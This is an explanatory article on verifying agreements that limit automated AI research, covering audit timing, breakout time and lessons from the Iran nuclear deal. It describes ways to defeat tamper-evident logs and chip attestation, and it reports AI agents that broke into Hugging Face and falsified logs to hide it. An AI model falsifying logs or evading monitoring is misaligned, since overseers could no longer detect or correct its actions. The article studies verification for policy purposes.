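# Delayed audit and real-time verification of limits on fast automated AI research

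## What delayed audit and real-time verification are, and why delay matters

Delayed audit and real-time verification are two ways of checking whether a party to an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) keeps its word. In a delayed audit, reviewers examine logs and other records days to months after the activity. In real-time verification, equipment checks the activity continuously and raises an alert within minutes to days if something looks forbidden. The agreement discussed here would restrict automated AI research, meaning AI development work (ideas, code, experiments, training) that AI agents mostly do in place of people. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as writing, running and fixing a program.

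The worry behind such an agreement is that using AI systems to improve AI systems could speed up progress so much that one country or company gains a decisive lead, which the others can no longer undo or counter. If that can happen quickly, auditors who discover a violation in spring, in records from the previous autumn, may be too late to prevent it.

### What an agreement might forbid, and who would check

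Since no such agreement exists, its terms are guesswork. It could cap the number of agents that a laboratory puts to work on AI development, require people to choose and approve each experiment, or forbid agents to train a successor model. It would probably limit chips and training runs as well, because outsiders can observe those more easily. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, covers three things that states might want to check: where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for large-scale training, and what the finished models can do. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not a neutral party. It holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.)

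A ban on automated research looks harder to check than a ban on big training runs. In a large run, clusters of chips exchange data at very high rates, which, as MIRI points out, makes the run stand out from power draw and network traffic alone. A thousand agents doing AI research are mostly running a finished model, and from outside they would look much like a thousand agents maintaining a bank's software. To tell the two apart, someone has to read what people asked the agents to do and what the agents wrote, which takes time and exposes the material that laboratories most want to keep secret.

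The checker could be a rival state or a joint body. A rival has a strong motive to look carefully, but the inspected side will fear espionage and third countries may not believe the accusations. A joint body, with staff from both sides or from an international agency, is easier to admit and more credible. It is probably also slower, because its members have to agree on a finding before anyone can act. Either could send inspectors. MIRI suggests an arrangement like the one under the START nuclear weapons treaty, with inspectors who count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and thinks this could begin almost immediately with current technology.

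A log is a time-stamped record of what agents and chips did, protected against undetected edits. A chip's log might record which program ran and for how long, while an agent's might record the instructions it received, the commands it issued and the files it changed. One standard protection is to put in every entry a fingerprint (a short number computed from the text) of the entry before it. Altering an old entry then breaks every fingerprint that follows, and if the other side receives the newest fingerprint every hour, nobody can rebuild the chain unnoticed. This only guards against later changes, so a cheater can still write an entry that is false from the start or run the forbidden work on chips that keep no log. The cheater could also be an AI agent. VOA, the US broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face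 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

MIRI lists re-running a fraction of the logged work, on hardware that both sides trust, as one way to catch false entries. The fraction can be small. Suppose a violator has disguised 300 jobs and auditors re-run one job in a hundred, picked at random. If a disguised job always fails the re-run, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An audit can therefore be very reliable even if it happens long after the work.

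An attestation is a signed statement by hardware or software about what it is running, which an outsider can check. In a typical design, the outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program loaded on it, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Including the number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement. The outsider then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of permitted programs. Checking in real time is conceivable because no person has to read anything. MIRI warns that current chip security isn't meant to withstand a well-resourced attacker, who could extract the key and use it to fake the chip's location, and presumably other statements too. An attestation also doesn't show what a program is being used for, so an approved coding agent would still pass the check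 if somebody asked it to design a better training method.

### A scale of delays

Delayed audit and real-time verification are opposite ends of a scale of detection delay, the time from the start of a violation to a confirmed finding. This delay consists of the wait until anybody looks at the records and the review time, which people spend reading, checking and disputing them.

A quarterly audit involves a long wait and plenty of review time. Daily review of the same logs cuts the wait to a day and leaves the review time about the same. Resident inspectors, who work at the data centre year-round, can ask questions on the spot and may notice things that no log contains, such as a new building or a night shift, but they can't follow thousands of agents by eye. Continuous monitoring with attestations cuts the wait to minutes.

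Real-time verification requires quick review of alerts as well as fast sensors. Permitted activity will set off some false alarms, and someone has to sort these from the other alerts before any alert can be treated as a finding. If the inspected side contests every alert for a month, the detection delay is a month, however fast the equipment.

### The timing condition

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation to a decisive result. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the result is a bomb's worth of material and where negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement used it as a yardstick. In AI the result would be a decisive lead. Response time runs from the confirmed finding to a countermeasure that takes effect: a data centre goes dark, chip deliveries stop, or the other side's own research programme gets going again. For verification to stop a violation,

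detection delay + response time < breakout time.

Breakout time less response time is the response window, and a finding helps only if it comes within this period.

Suppose auditors come every quarter, and a laboratory starts a forbidden research programme the day after they leave, as any violator who knew the schedule would. The auditors return after about 13 weeks. Suppose they then need four weeks to read the logs, re-run samples and hear the laboratory's objections, and that governments act within another two weeks, which is optimistic.

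| | Breakout time of one year | Breakout time of six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors return | week 13 | week 13 |
| Finding confirmed | week 17 | week 17 |
| Countermeasure takes effect | week 19 | week 19 |
| Violator reaches a decisive lead | week 52 | week 6 |
| Margin | 33 weeks to spare | 13 weeks too late |

The audit works with time to spare if the breakout time is a year, even if a dispute lasts six months. But a violator who needs only six weeks will finish seven weeks before the auditors return.

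More frequent audits alone would not be enough in the six-week case. By the same condition, the interval between audits has to be shorter than the breakout time minus review and response time. With a year of breakout time, the limit is 52 − 4 − 2 = 46 weeks, so an audit every six months would be enough. With six weeks, the limit is 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, so even daily audits would fail unless review became faster. If reviewers could finish in one week, the limit would rise to three weeks, and an audit every two weeks would be enough.

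Surprise visits help somewhat, because a violator can't pick a safe date if auditors are equally likely to arrive on any day. But with six weeks of breakout time and a one-week review, auditors would have to arrive within three weeks of the start of the violation. If they visit four times a year on average, the chance of that is 1 − e^(−3/13), or about 21%. That might deter a nervous violator, but it would hardly reassure a country that expects to lose everything in the other 79% of cases.

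Even perfect detection may not help if the response is slow. If governments need two months to agree on sanctions and the breakout time is six weeks, an alert in the first minute would still come too late. Real-time verification therefore makes sense only if somebody is ready to act on the alerts, probably under rules the parties have agreed beforehand.

All of this depends on knowing the breakout time, which nobody knows for AI. The parties would have to guess it when they write the agreement. Breakout time depends on how far each party has already progressed, and it may shrink as models improve, while the audit schedule stays fixed by the treaty.

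### What a late finding is still good for

Verification can deter a violation, stop one in time, or establish afterwards what happened. Only stopping a violation strictly depends on meeting the timing condition, so a system that fails the condition may still be useful for the other two purposes.

Anti-doping authorities store athletes' samples and can retest them up to ten years later, with methods that didn't exist on the day of the race. The prospect of retesting gives athletes a reason not to dope, and the records are eventually corrected, but nobody can re-run the race.

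Delayed audits can still deter violations as long as the punishment hurts when it arrives. A sprinter who wins by doping is still subject to the anti-doping agency, but a state with a decisive lead could ignore sanctions, more or less by definition. The prospect of a late finding should therefore work best on violations that might fail or fall short, and on violators who will still be vulnerable when the auditors report. It works worst on the quick and complete success that everyone fears most. One can formally model how likely detection has to be before cheating stops being worthwhile.

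Establishing what happened has no such deadline and is still valuable. A falsely accused government can clear itself by opening its logs. Engineers can learn how an agent got past its limits. Real-time monitoring also depends on good records of what the agents were doing, because checking them is the quickest way to find out whether an alert is a false alarm.

### Where things stand

No government has signed an agreement of this kind. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, but it is not binding. The two leading countries are in talks that are a long way from verification.

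The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, alongside a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the agreement from the Chinese side, and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported it based on a White House fact sheet.

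US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, as reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. A government secretly running forbidden research would have no reason to report it through the channel. The channel might still shorten response time a little, because a state that found a violation by other means would know whom to contact.

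Donald Trump's remarks after the September summit leave little room for anything more intrusive, including audits and live monitoring, which both require some openness. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also saw no reason to share: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

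The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump spoke in favour of at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what those might be, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

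The most concrete result came out after the talks, when Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

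Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described the round of talks as planned for that month. UDN's short news item *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or, if they did, what they agreed.

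## The Iran nuclear agreement: a year of breakout time and what it bought

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. American negotiators chose the limits by first deciding how much breakout time they wanted. At the start of the talks, Iran's breakout time was commonly estimated at two to three months. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. That would give inspectors time to notice a violation, and governments time to argue about it and respond, before Iran had the material for a bomb.

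### How the limits add up to a year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. Fuel for power stations needs a few per cent and a weapon about 90%. Iran raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) in centrifuges, which split the feed into a richer product and poorer leftovers, the tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, then F = P + T, and

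work = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed), with V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream. The uranium-235 also has to balance, which fixes how much feed a kilogram of product needs.

*Coming Up Short*, a Substack post by strategicsimplicity on breakout scenarios, uses a deliberately crude model to estimate the enrichment work for a bomb. Making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 40 kg of 3.67% uranium and 40 separative work units (SWU). But making each of those 40 kg from natural uranium had already taken 4.7 SWU, or 188 SWU in all. A country that has stockpiled 3.67% reactor fuel has therefore already done more than four-fifths of the enrichment work for a bomb.

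The last step in producing 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% takes 1,000 kg of feed and 1,000 SWU. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. The breakout times below use the higher figure and assume that Iran adds no machines and loses no time rearranging the pipes.

| Uranium in hand at the start | Work left | With 9,000 IR-1s | With 5,060 IR-1s |
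|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,700 SWU | 7.6 months | 13.5 months |
| 300 kg at 3.67% | 4,290 SWU | 5.7 months | 10.2 months |
| 1,000 kg or more at 3.67% | 1,000 SWU | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |

Before the agreement, Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges, and the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimated that its low-enriched stock was enough for about seven warheads. The bottom row shows this case, with six weeks of enrichment. Re-piping the centrifuges would lengthen that towards the common estimate of two to three months.

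The JCPOA moved Iran to the middle row and last column of the table. Under the text that the UN Security Council (2016) circulated, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For 15 years it could not enrich beyond 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level. On the table's figures, cutting the centrifuges alone would have added about one month of breakout time and capping the stockpile alone a little over four, but doing both added nine. Defense One points out that negotiators could allow more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges.

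Two simplifications make the model's result too short. Only about 203 kg of 300 kg of UF6 is uranium, and 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% is about a tenth less than the usual definition of a bomb's worth. Correcting both brings the work to about 5,400 SWU, or nearly 13 months for 5,060 machines. But a government racing for a bomb would install more machines as it went. With 340 extra IR-1s a month, strategicsimplicity estimates nine months plus time for re-piping, which is also close to a year.

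Not everyone accepted the one-year estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* gives eight months, because Iran could have redeployed about 1,000 stored centrifuges of a more powerful type. American officials had assumed in 2015 that it wouldn't. After 2018 Iran did redeploy such machines, and fairly quickly, which supports the lower figure. Before the terms were final, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) had objected that Washington showed little sign of demanding the intrusive inspections needed to verify that Iran had no sizeable undeclared stock of centrifuges. The estimate depended on guesses about how Iran might cheat, but different guesses changed it by months, and the physics prevented a much larger change.

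### How often inspectors need to look

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had been matching inspection intervals to breakout times long before the JCPOA. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), or 8 kg of plutonium, and both figures allow for manufacturing losses.

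The IAEA estimates conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and has the rest of the bomb ready. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets a detection goal for each class of material and writes that detection time should correspond roughly to conversion time.

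| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, as metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same, as pure chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | one year |

The goals match conversion times only loosely, and they err toward allowing too much time. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have its bomb parts about three weeks before the next inspection was due. Even where the goal equals the conversion time, inspectors would discover the diversion on about the day the parts were ready, leaving no time to respond. The goals therefore fail the timing condition for the most dangerous materials, at least against a state as well prepared as the IAEA assumes.

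They may still deter. In the 2022 edition of its glossary, the IAEA attributes deterrence to "the risk of early detection" and admits that nobody can really quantify it. The agency does quantify its sampling. When it checks a state's nuclear accounts, it plans for a 90% chance of noticing a missing quantity at the "high" level and a 20% chance at the "low" level. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, because inspectors have to investigate each discrepancy.

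The JCPOA avoided the weak rows of the table by barring Iran from making the materials they cover. For 15 years Iran was to make no highly enriched uranium and separate no plutonium. Nearly everything inspectors had to watch therefore belonged to the slow class with the one-year goal, and they watched it far more often than once a year.

### Daily access and the 24 days

At declared sites, detection was close to real time. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plant at Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow every day. The agreement also let the IAEA use instruments that measure enrichment continuously and electronic seals that report automatically when somebody breaks them. If inspectors had confirmed a violation within a week, Iran would have used about 2% of its breakout time.

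James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, therefore thought Iran was unlikely to break out at its declared plants. In *Iran Ain’t Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, Acton (2015) worried more about a secret parallel programme, or "sneak-out". Iran had previously failed to declare three of the four facilities where it had enriched uranium.

The procedure for suspect sites was much slower. If the IAEA asked to see one and Iran objected, the two had 14 days to agree on terms, according to Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell*. If they failed, the dispute went to the Joint Commission, a committee of the parties, which had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to comply. The process could therefore take 24 days, and Iran would be in breach if it refused on day 25.

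Critics such as Senator Tom Cotton objected to the 24 days because the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, had said in April that he expected "anytime, anywhere" access. Acton replied that the delay made no material difference. Inspectors swab surfaces, and laboratories can detect tiny traces of nuclear material in the samples even years later. Iran scrubbed the Kalaye Electric Factory after its secret programme was exposed in 2002, and Syria cleaned up the site at Al Kibar after Israel bombed its reactor there in 2007, but the IAEA still found nuclear material at both.

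Those cases are good evidence that a violator can't easily hide what it did, but weak evidence that inspectors will find it in time. In Syria, Israel had already destroyed the reactor, acting on its own intelligence, when the IAEA took its samples. At Kalaye, the inspectors were reconstructing work that Iran had already done. Acton himself credits the samples with persuading the IAEA's board to formally find non-compliance, which means they established what had happened. Also, only work with nuclear material leaves such traces. A violator can move a workshop for centrifuge parts, or a computer that simulates explosions, within 24 days and leave nothing for the laboratory to find.

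Whether the 24 days mattered depends on breakout time. UN sanctions could return within 30 days of a formal complaint, so even at the fastest, the response might come 54 days after the request for access, or later if the laboratory or the diplomats were slow. A year of breakout time leaves ten months in which somebody has to become suspicious and request access, while two months leaves about a week.

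No clause could limit how long it would take for anyone to suspect cheating, but Acton has a better argument than the one about dust for why it might be noticed early. The IAEA was also to monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate and centrifuge components, and the parties would oversee nuclear imports. A cheater would therefore need a secret supply chain as well as a secret plant, and each purchase would give foreign intelligence services another chance to detect the effort. Defense One adds that a breakout using only secret sites would take Iran much longer than one from the declared plants. Still, Acton concedes that small centrifuge plants are hard to find and that nothing guarantees they would be detected.

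### From withdrawal to war

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. About a year later, Iran began to exceed them, more or less openly. It passed the 300 kg cap in July 2019 and began enriching to 60% in April 2021.

Iran then cut back the inspectors' rights in February 2021, though a stopgap arrangement with the IAEA preserved some of the surveillance cameras and data collection. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) reports that this arrangement had collapsed by September 2022, and puts Iran's enrichment capacity at 16,600 SWU a year, more than three times what the JCPOA had allowed. According to strategicsimplicity, external monitoring of centrifuge manufacture had largely ended in 2021, so outsiders could not tell how many machines Iran had in reserve.

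Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports an IAEA estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% by 13 June 2025. By the formula, with tails of 20%, producing a significant quantity of 90% uranium takes about 50 kg of such feed and some 60 SWU, which is less than two days' work at the 2022 capacity. The stock was enough for about nine bombs. American estimates of breakout time, which allow for time to rearrange the centrifuges, had fallen to about a week or less, compared with a year under the agreement.

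On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran told the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the visit never took place because Israel began bombing that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

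Only then did the response that the parties had agreed in 2015 arrive. Britain, France and Germany filed the formal complaint in late August 2025, and UN sanctions came back a month later. The 30-day clause worked as written, more than six years after Iran passed the first limit. (Washington had tried to trigger it in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that a country that had left the agreement couldn't use it.)

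A second war began on 28 February 2026. When Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran's pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). He expected inspectors to return to the enrichment sites. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, says that fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement (Báo Mới, *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'*).

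Inspectors did not regain full access. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By November the agency still didn't know precisely where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The only site inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr, reports Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, and the highly enriched stock remained unaccounted for. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, but its inspectors had not seen it for a year and a half. This does not prove that Iran has diverted any, as Libnanews stresses, but the agency can't rule it out. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency had no right to demand inspections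 while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

Inspectors reported Iran's steps beyond the enrichment limits every quarter, and Iran announced many of them itself, so late detection was not the problem. Governments lacked an agreed response that they were willing and able to use. The United States had already reimposed its own sanctions, so it had less left to threaten, and the Europeans delayed reimposing theirs for years in the hope of reviving the agreement. When Israel and the United States finally used force, they wrecked the plants, and the inspectors lost track of the uranium. Faster sensors would not have changed much of this. The history doesn't show whether the full monitoring would have caught a secret dash for a bomb, because as far as anyone knows Iran never tried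 one while that monitoring was in place.

A new agreement would probably give less breakout time than the old one, because a treaty can remove uranium and centrifuges but not the skill Iran's engineers have gained. They have learned to install about six cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) a month, with machines about six times as productive as the IR-1. That would add some 6,000 SWU of yearly capacity every month, more than the whole JCPOA allowance. In strategicsimplicity's model, a return to the 2015 limits would now give four to five months. Even scrapping every centrifuge and removing all enriched uranium would give only six or seven. The model assumes that Iran still has the machines or can build them, which may not be true after two wars.

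### What carries over to AI

Some writers on AI policy, including Miles Brundage, have drawn on the Iran case, and some proposed AI agreements copy its breakout standard. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes the broadest comparison, reviewing treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Russian arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq, for example, nearly built a bomb in secret facilities while inspectors were visiting the declared ones.

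Baker argues that states have to catch violators quickly and reliably, or more states will cheat, some only because they expect others to. Baker says the IAEA's intervals of one, three and twelve months are meant to catch a diversion before the state can finish a weapon, but adds that critics call them outdated because enrichment is now much faster. A fixed audit schedule for AI might also become outdated as the technology improves.

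Baker also describes two practices that shorten the delay. The United States and the Soviet Union posted teams of 30 inspectors at three missile factories. The inspectors lived nearby and worked around the clock, checking everything that left the gate and was large enough to hold a banned missile. The other practice is a rule that lets the IAEA report a state to the Security Council when it can't verify compliance, without having to prove that the state is building a bomb. In an AI agreement, such a rule could spare reviewers months of argument about what an agent was doing during a gap in the logs. But the rule doesn't guarantee speed. Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites in June 2025, and the board didn't refer the case until 15 months later.

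Baker concludes that with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than tasks that nuclear inspectors have managed. This conclusion covers rules on training large models, checked through mechanisms on the chips. The obstacles Baker compares are secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent. The nuclear comparison is weaker on a separate issue, which is how quickly a violation benefits the violator.

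The JCPOA's enforcers were far stronger than Iran. Acton counted on the threat of American bombing to deter Iran from throwing out the inspectors and building a weapon openly. The violator of an AI agreement might be the United States or China, which nobody can threaten in the same way.

Uranium is also easy to measure and remove. Inspectors can weigh it, and a state that has too much can dilute it or ship it abroad, as Iran did with most of its stock in 2015. A trained model fits on a few disks, takes minutes to copy, and leaves no physical traces when deleted. A 24-day delay therefore can't be defended in the same way for AI research, unless protected logs of all the work replace those traces. A better training method is even harder to take back, since it may be a page of notes or an idea in somebody's head.

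Enrichment proceeds at a calculable rate, so anyone who knows the stock and the number of centrifuges can work out the breakout time. The estimates for the JCPOA discussed above differed by four months. AI research has no equivalent of the SWU. It also lacks an equivalent of the significant quantity, because nobody can say in advance how much better a model must be to give its owner a decisive lead.

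Finally, AI agents that do AI research might improve the agents that do the next round, whereas enriched uranium does not speed up further enrichment. A stock of 60% uranium means less work remains, but it doesn't make the centrifuges spin faster, and Iran's better machines came from years of work by human engineers. Suppose a forbidden AI project has four equal steps, and each takes half as long as the one before, so they take eight weeks, then four, two and one. Auditors who arrive after eight weeks find a quarter of the work done. If they assume a constant pace, as they could with centrifuges, they will expect the rest to take another 24 weeks, but it will take seven.

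## How fast a violation could become decisive in AI

A forbidden project in which each step takes half as long as the one before is only an illustration. Whether automated research could produce a decisive lead within weeks depends on how far the permitted systems are from the decisive level, how much automation speeds up research, and how much compute (chips and time on them) the violator has.

### Distance, speed and compute

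A convenient unit for the distance is a year of ordinary progress, at the pace AI has kept up recently. If the multiplier stays constant,

breakout time = distance ÷ multiplier.

| Distance in ordinary progress | At 2x | At 10x | At 13x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 13 weeks | under 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| One year | 26 weeks | about 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Three years | 78 weeks | 16 weeks | 12 weeks |

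Anyone who says a violator could win in weeks is therefore assuming either a large multiplier or a decisive level that is already close. If that level is one year away at the normal pace, a breakout in six weeks requires a multiplier of almost 9.

Nobody knows how far AI systems are from giving a violator a decisive advantage, but the distance is greater if the parties stop early, while their systems are weak, than if they stop at the last moment. The time a violator needs also depends on whether the others have stopped completely. If they have, a violator working at twice the ordinary pace gets a year ahead in six months. If the agreement lets them continue at the ordinary pace, it needs a full year.

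Ordinary progress also comes partly from buying chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates the yearly growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. It multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to 10.

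A violator who can't get more chips has only the factor of 3 a year from software. Matching one year of ordinary progress then takes 2.1 years' worth of software progress, because 3^2.1 is about 10. At a tenfold multiplier, that takes 11 weeks instead of five, and doing it in four weeks would require a multiplier of 27. Estimates of the software factor vary a lot, and a higher one would shorten these times.

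### How much automation speeds up research now

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude counts as leading work that it completes autonomously while people supervise only at a high level. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate is not independent.

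AI's share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, the staff could finish the rest in 74% of the time, a multiplier of 1/0.74, or 1.35. By the same formula, a multiplier of 10 requires AI to do 90% of the work, and 13 requires 92%. This is crude, because AI also helps people with the rest and agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for. But it shows why the last few tasks that need people have such a large effect on the speedup.

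In a 2026 survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold. Research may speed up less than this, because a programmer who works four times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

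Benchmark results for finished models are mixed on whether progress has recently sped up. IFP, a US think tank, notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group independent of the laboratories, saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

METR has also tested agents on a real research task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions, and that people need very roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed. The test is hard because volunteers had already found the easy gains, but a frontier laboratory's training code is presumably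 well optimised too.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent of this kind to a robot that helps pick apples but so far reaches only the low ones. If that remains true, a violator who suddenly deployed thousands of agents would make a burst of progress and then slow down.

### The case for a breakout in weeks

At current multipliers, breakout from a distance of one year would take half a year or more. The argument that it could take only weeks depends on what happens once AI systems do all of the research. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop in which automated researchers make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more and better automated researchers, which improve the software further. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running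 costs, one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now.

The loop faces diminishing returns because good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number r, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. After full automation, doubling efficiency also doubles effort, since the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, and a year's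 worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

How the gains are spread over those 18 months matters to an auditor. In the simplest model with a constant r, the pace after t months is 1/(1 − t/T) times the starting pace. If the pace has grown tenfold by month 18, T is 20 months.

| Time since full automation | Pace compared with today | Ordinary progress gained so far |
|---|---|---|
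| 6 months | 1.4x | 0.6 years |
| 12 months | 2.5x | 1.5 years |
| 18 months | 10x | 3.8 years |

(At month 20 the formula gives an infinite pace, so it must stop being valid before then.) More than half of the gain comes in the last six months. A violator who starts at the beginning of this curve is slow for most of a year, and half-yearly audits would have a good chance of catching it in time. But if the parties sign only after their laboratories have reached the tenfold pace, a violator who switches the agents back on gains a year of ordinary progress every five weeks from the first day. On this model, breakout time is far longer if the agreement is signed before full automation than after it.

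Much of the theory comes from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who also co-wrote the joint paper. Davidson and Daniel Eth estimated in 2025 that, with a fixed number of researchers, software progress keeps accelerating only if there is additional feedback, such as better AI systems doing more of the research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth even if some tasks resist automation. That result matters less for a violator in a hurry, because new chip factories take years to build and a secret project can't easily sell what it makes.

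In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage (2025) writes that AI breakout times could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds "for some very specific but important change to occur", which is much shorter than these models suggest. He adds that this isn't self-evident and that the most dangerous activities may take months or more. One of his examples is a company that disables a safety feature because it was slowing down its automated research. Someone can do that in seconds, and an inspector may never notice. The company would still have to run the research afterwards, though, so the speed of the initial change is little evidence of how soon the violation would become decisive.

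Some forecasters expect full automation soon. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a chance of 60% or more that AI research without any human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. A simple METR forecast, cited by IFP, has AI automating over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These are opinions or extrapolations about when AI research might become fully automated. Negotiators could use them to estimate how long they have to reach an agreement before breakout times shrink, but not how short those times would become.

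### The case for a longer breakout

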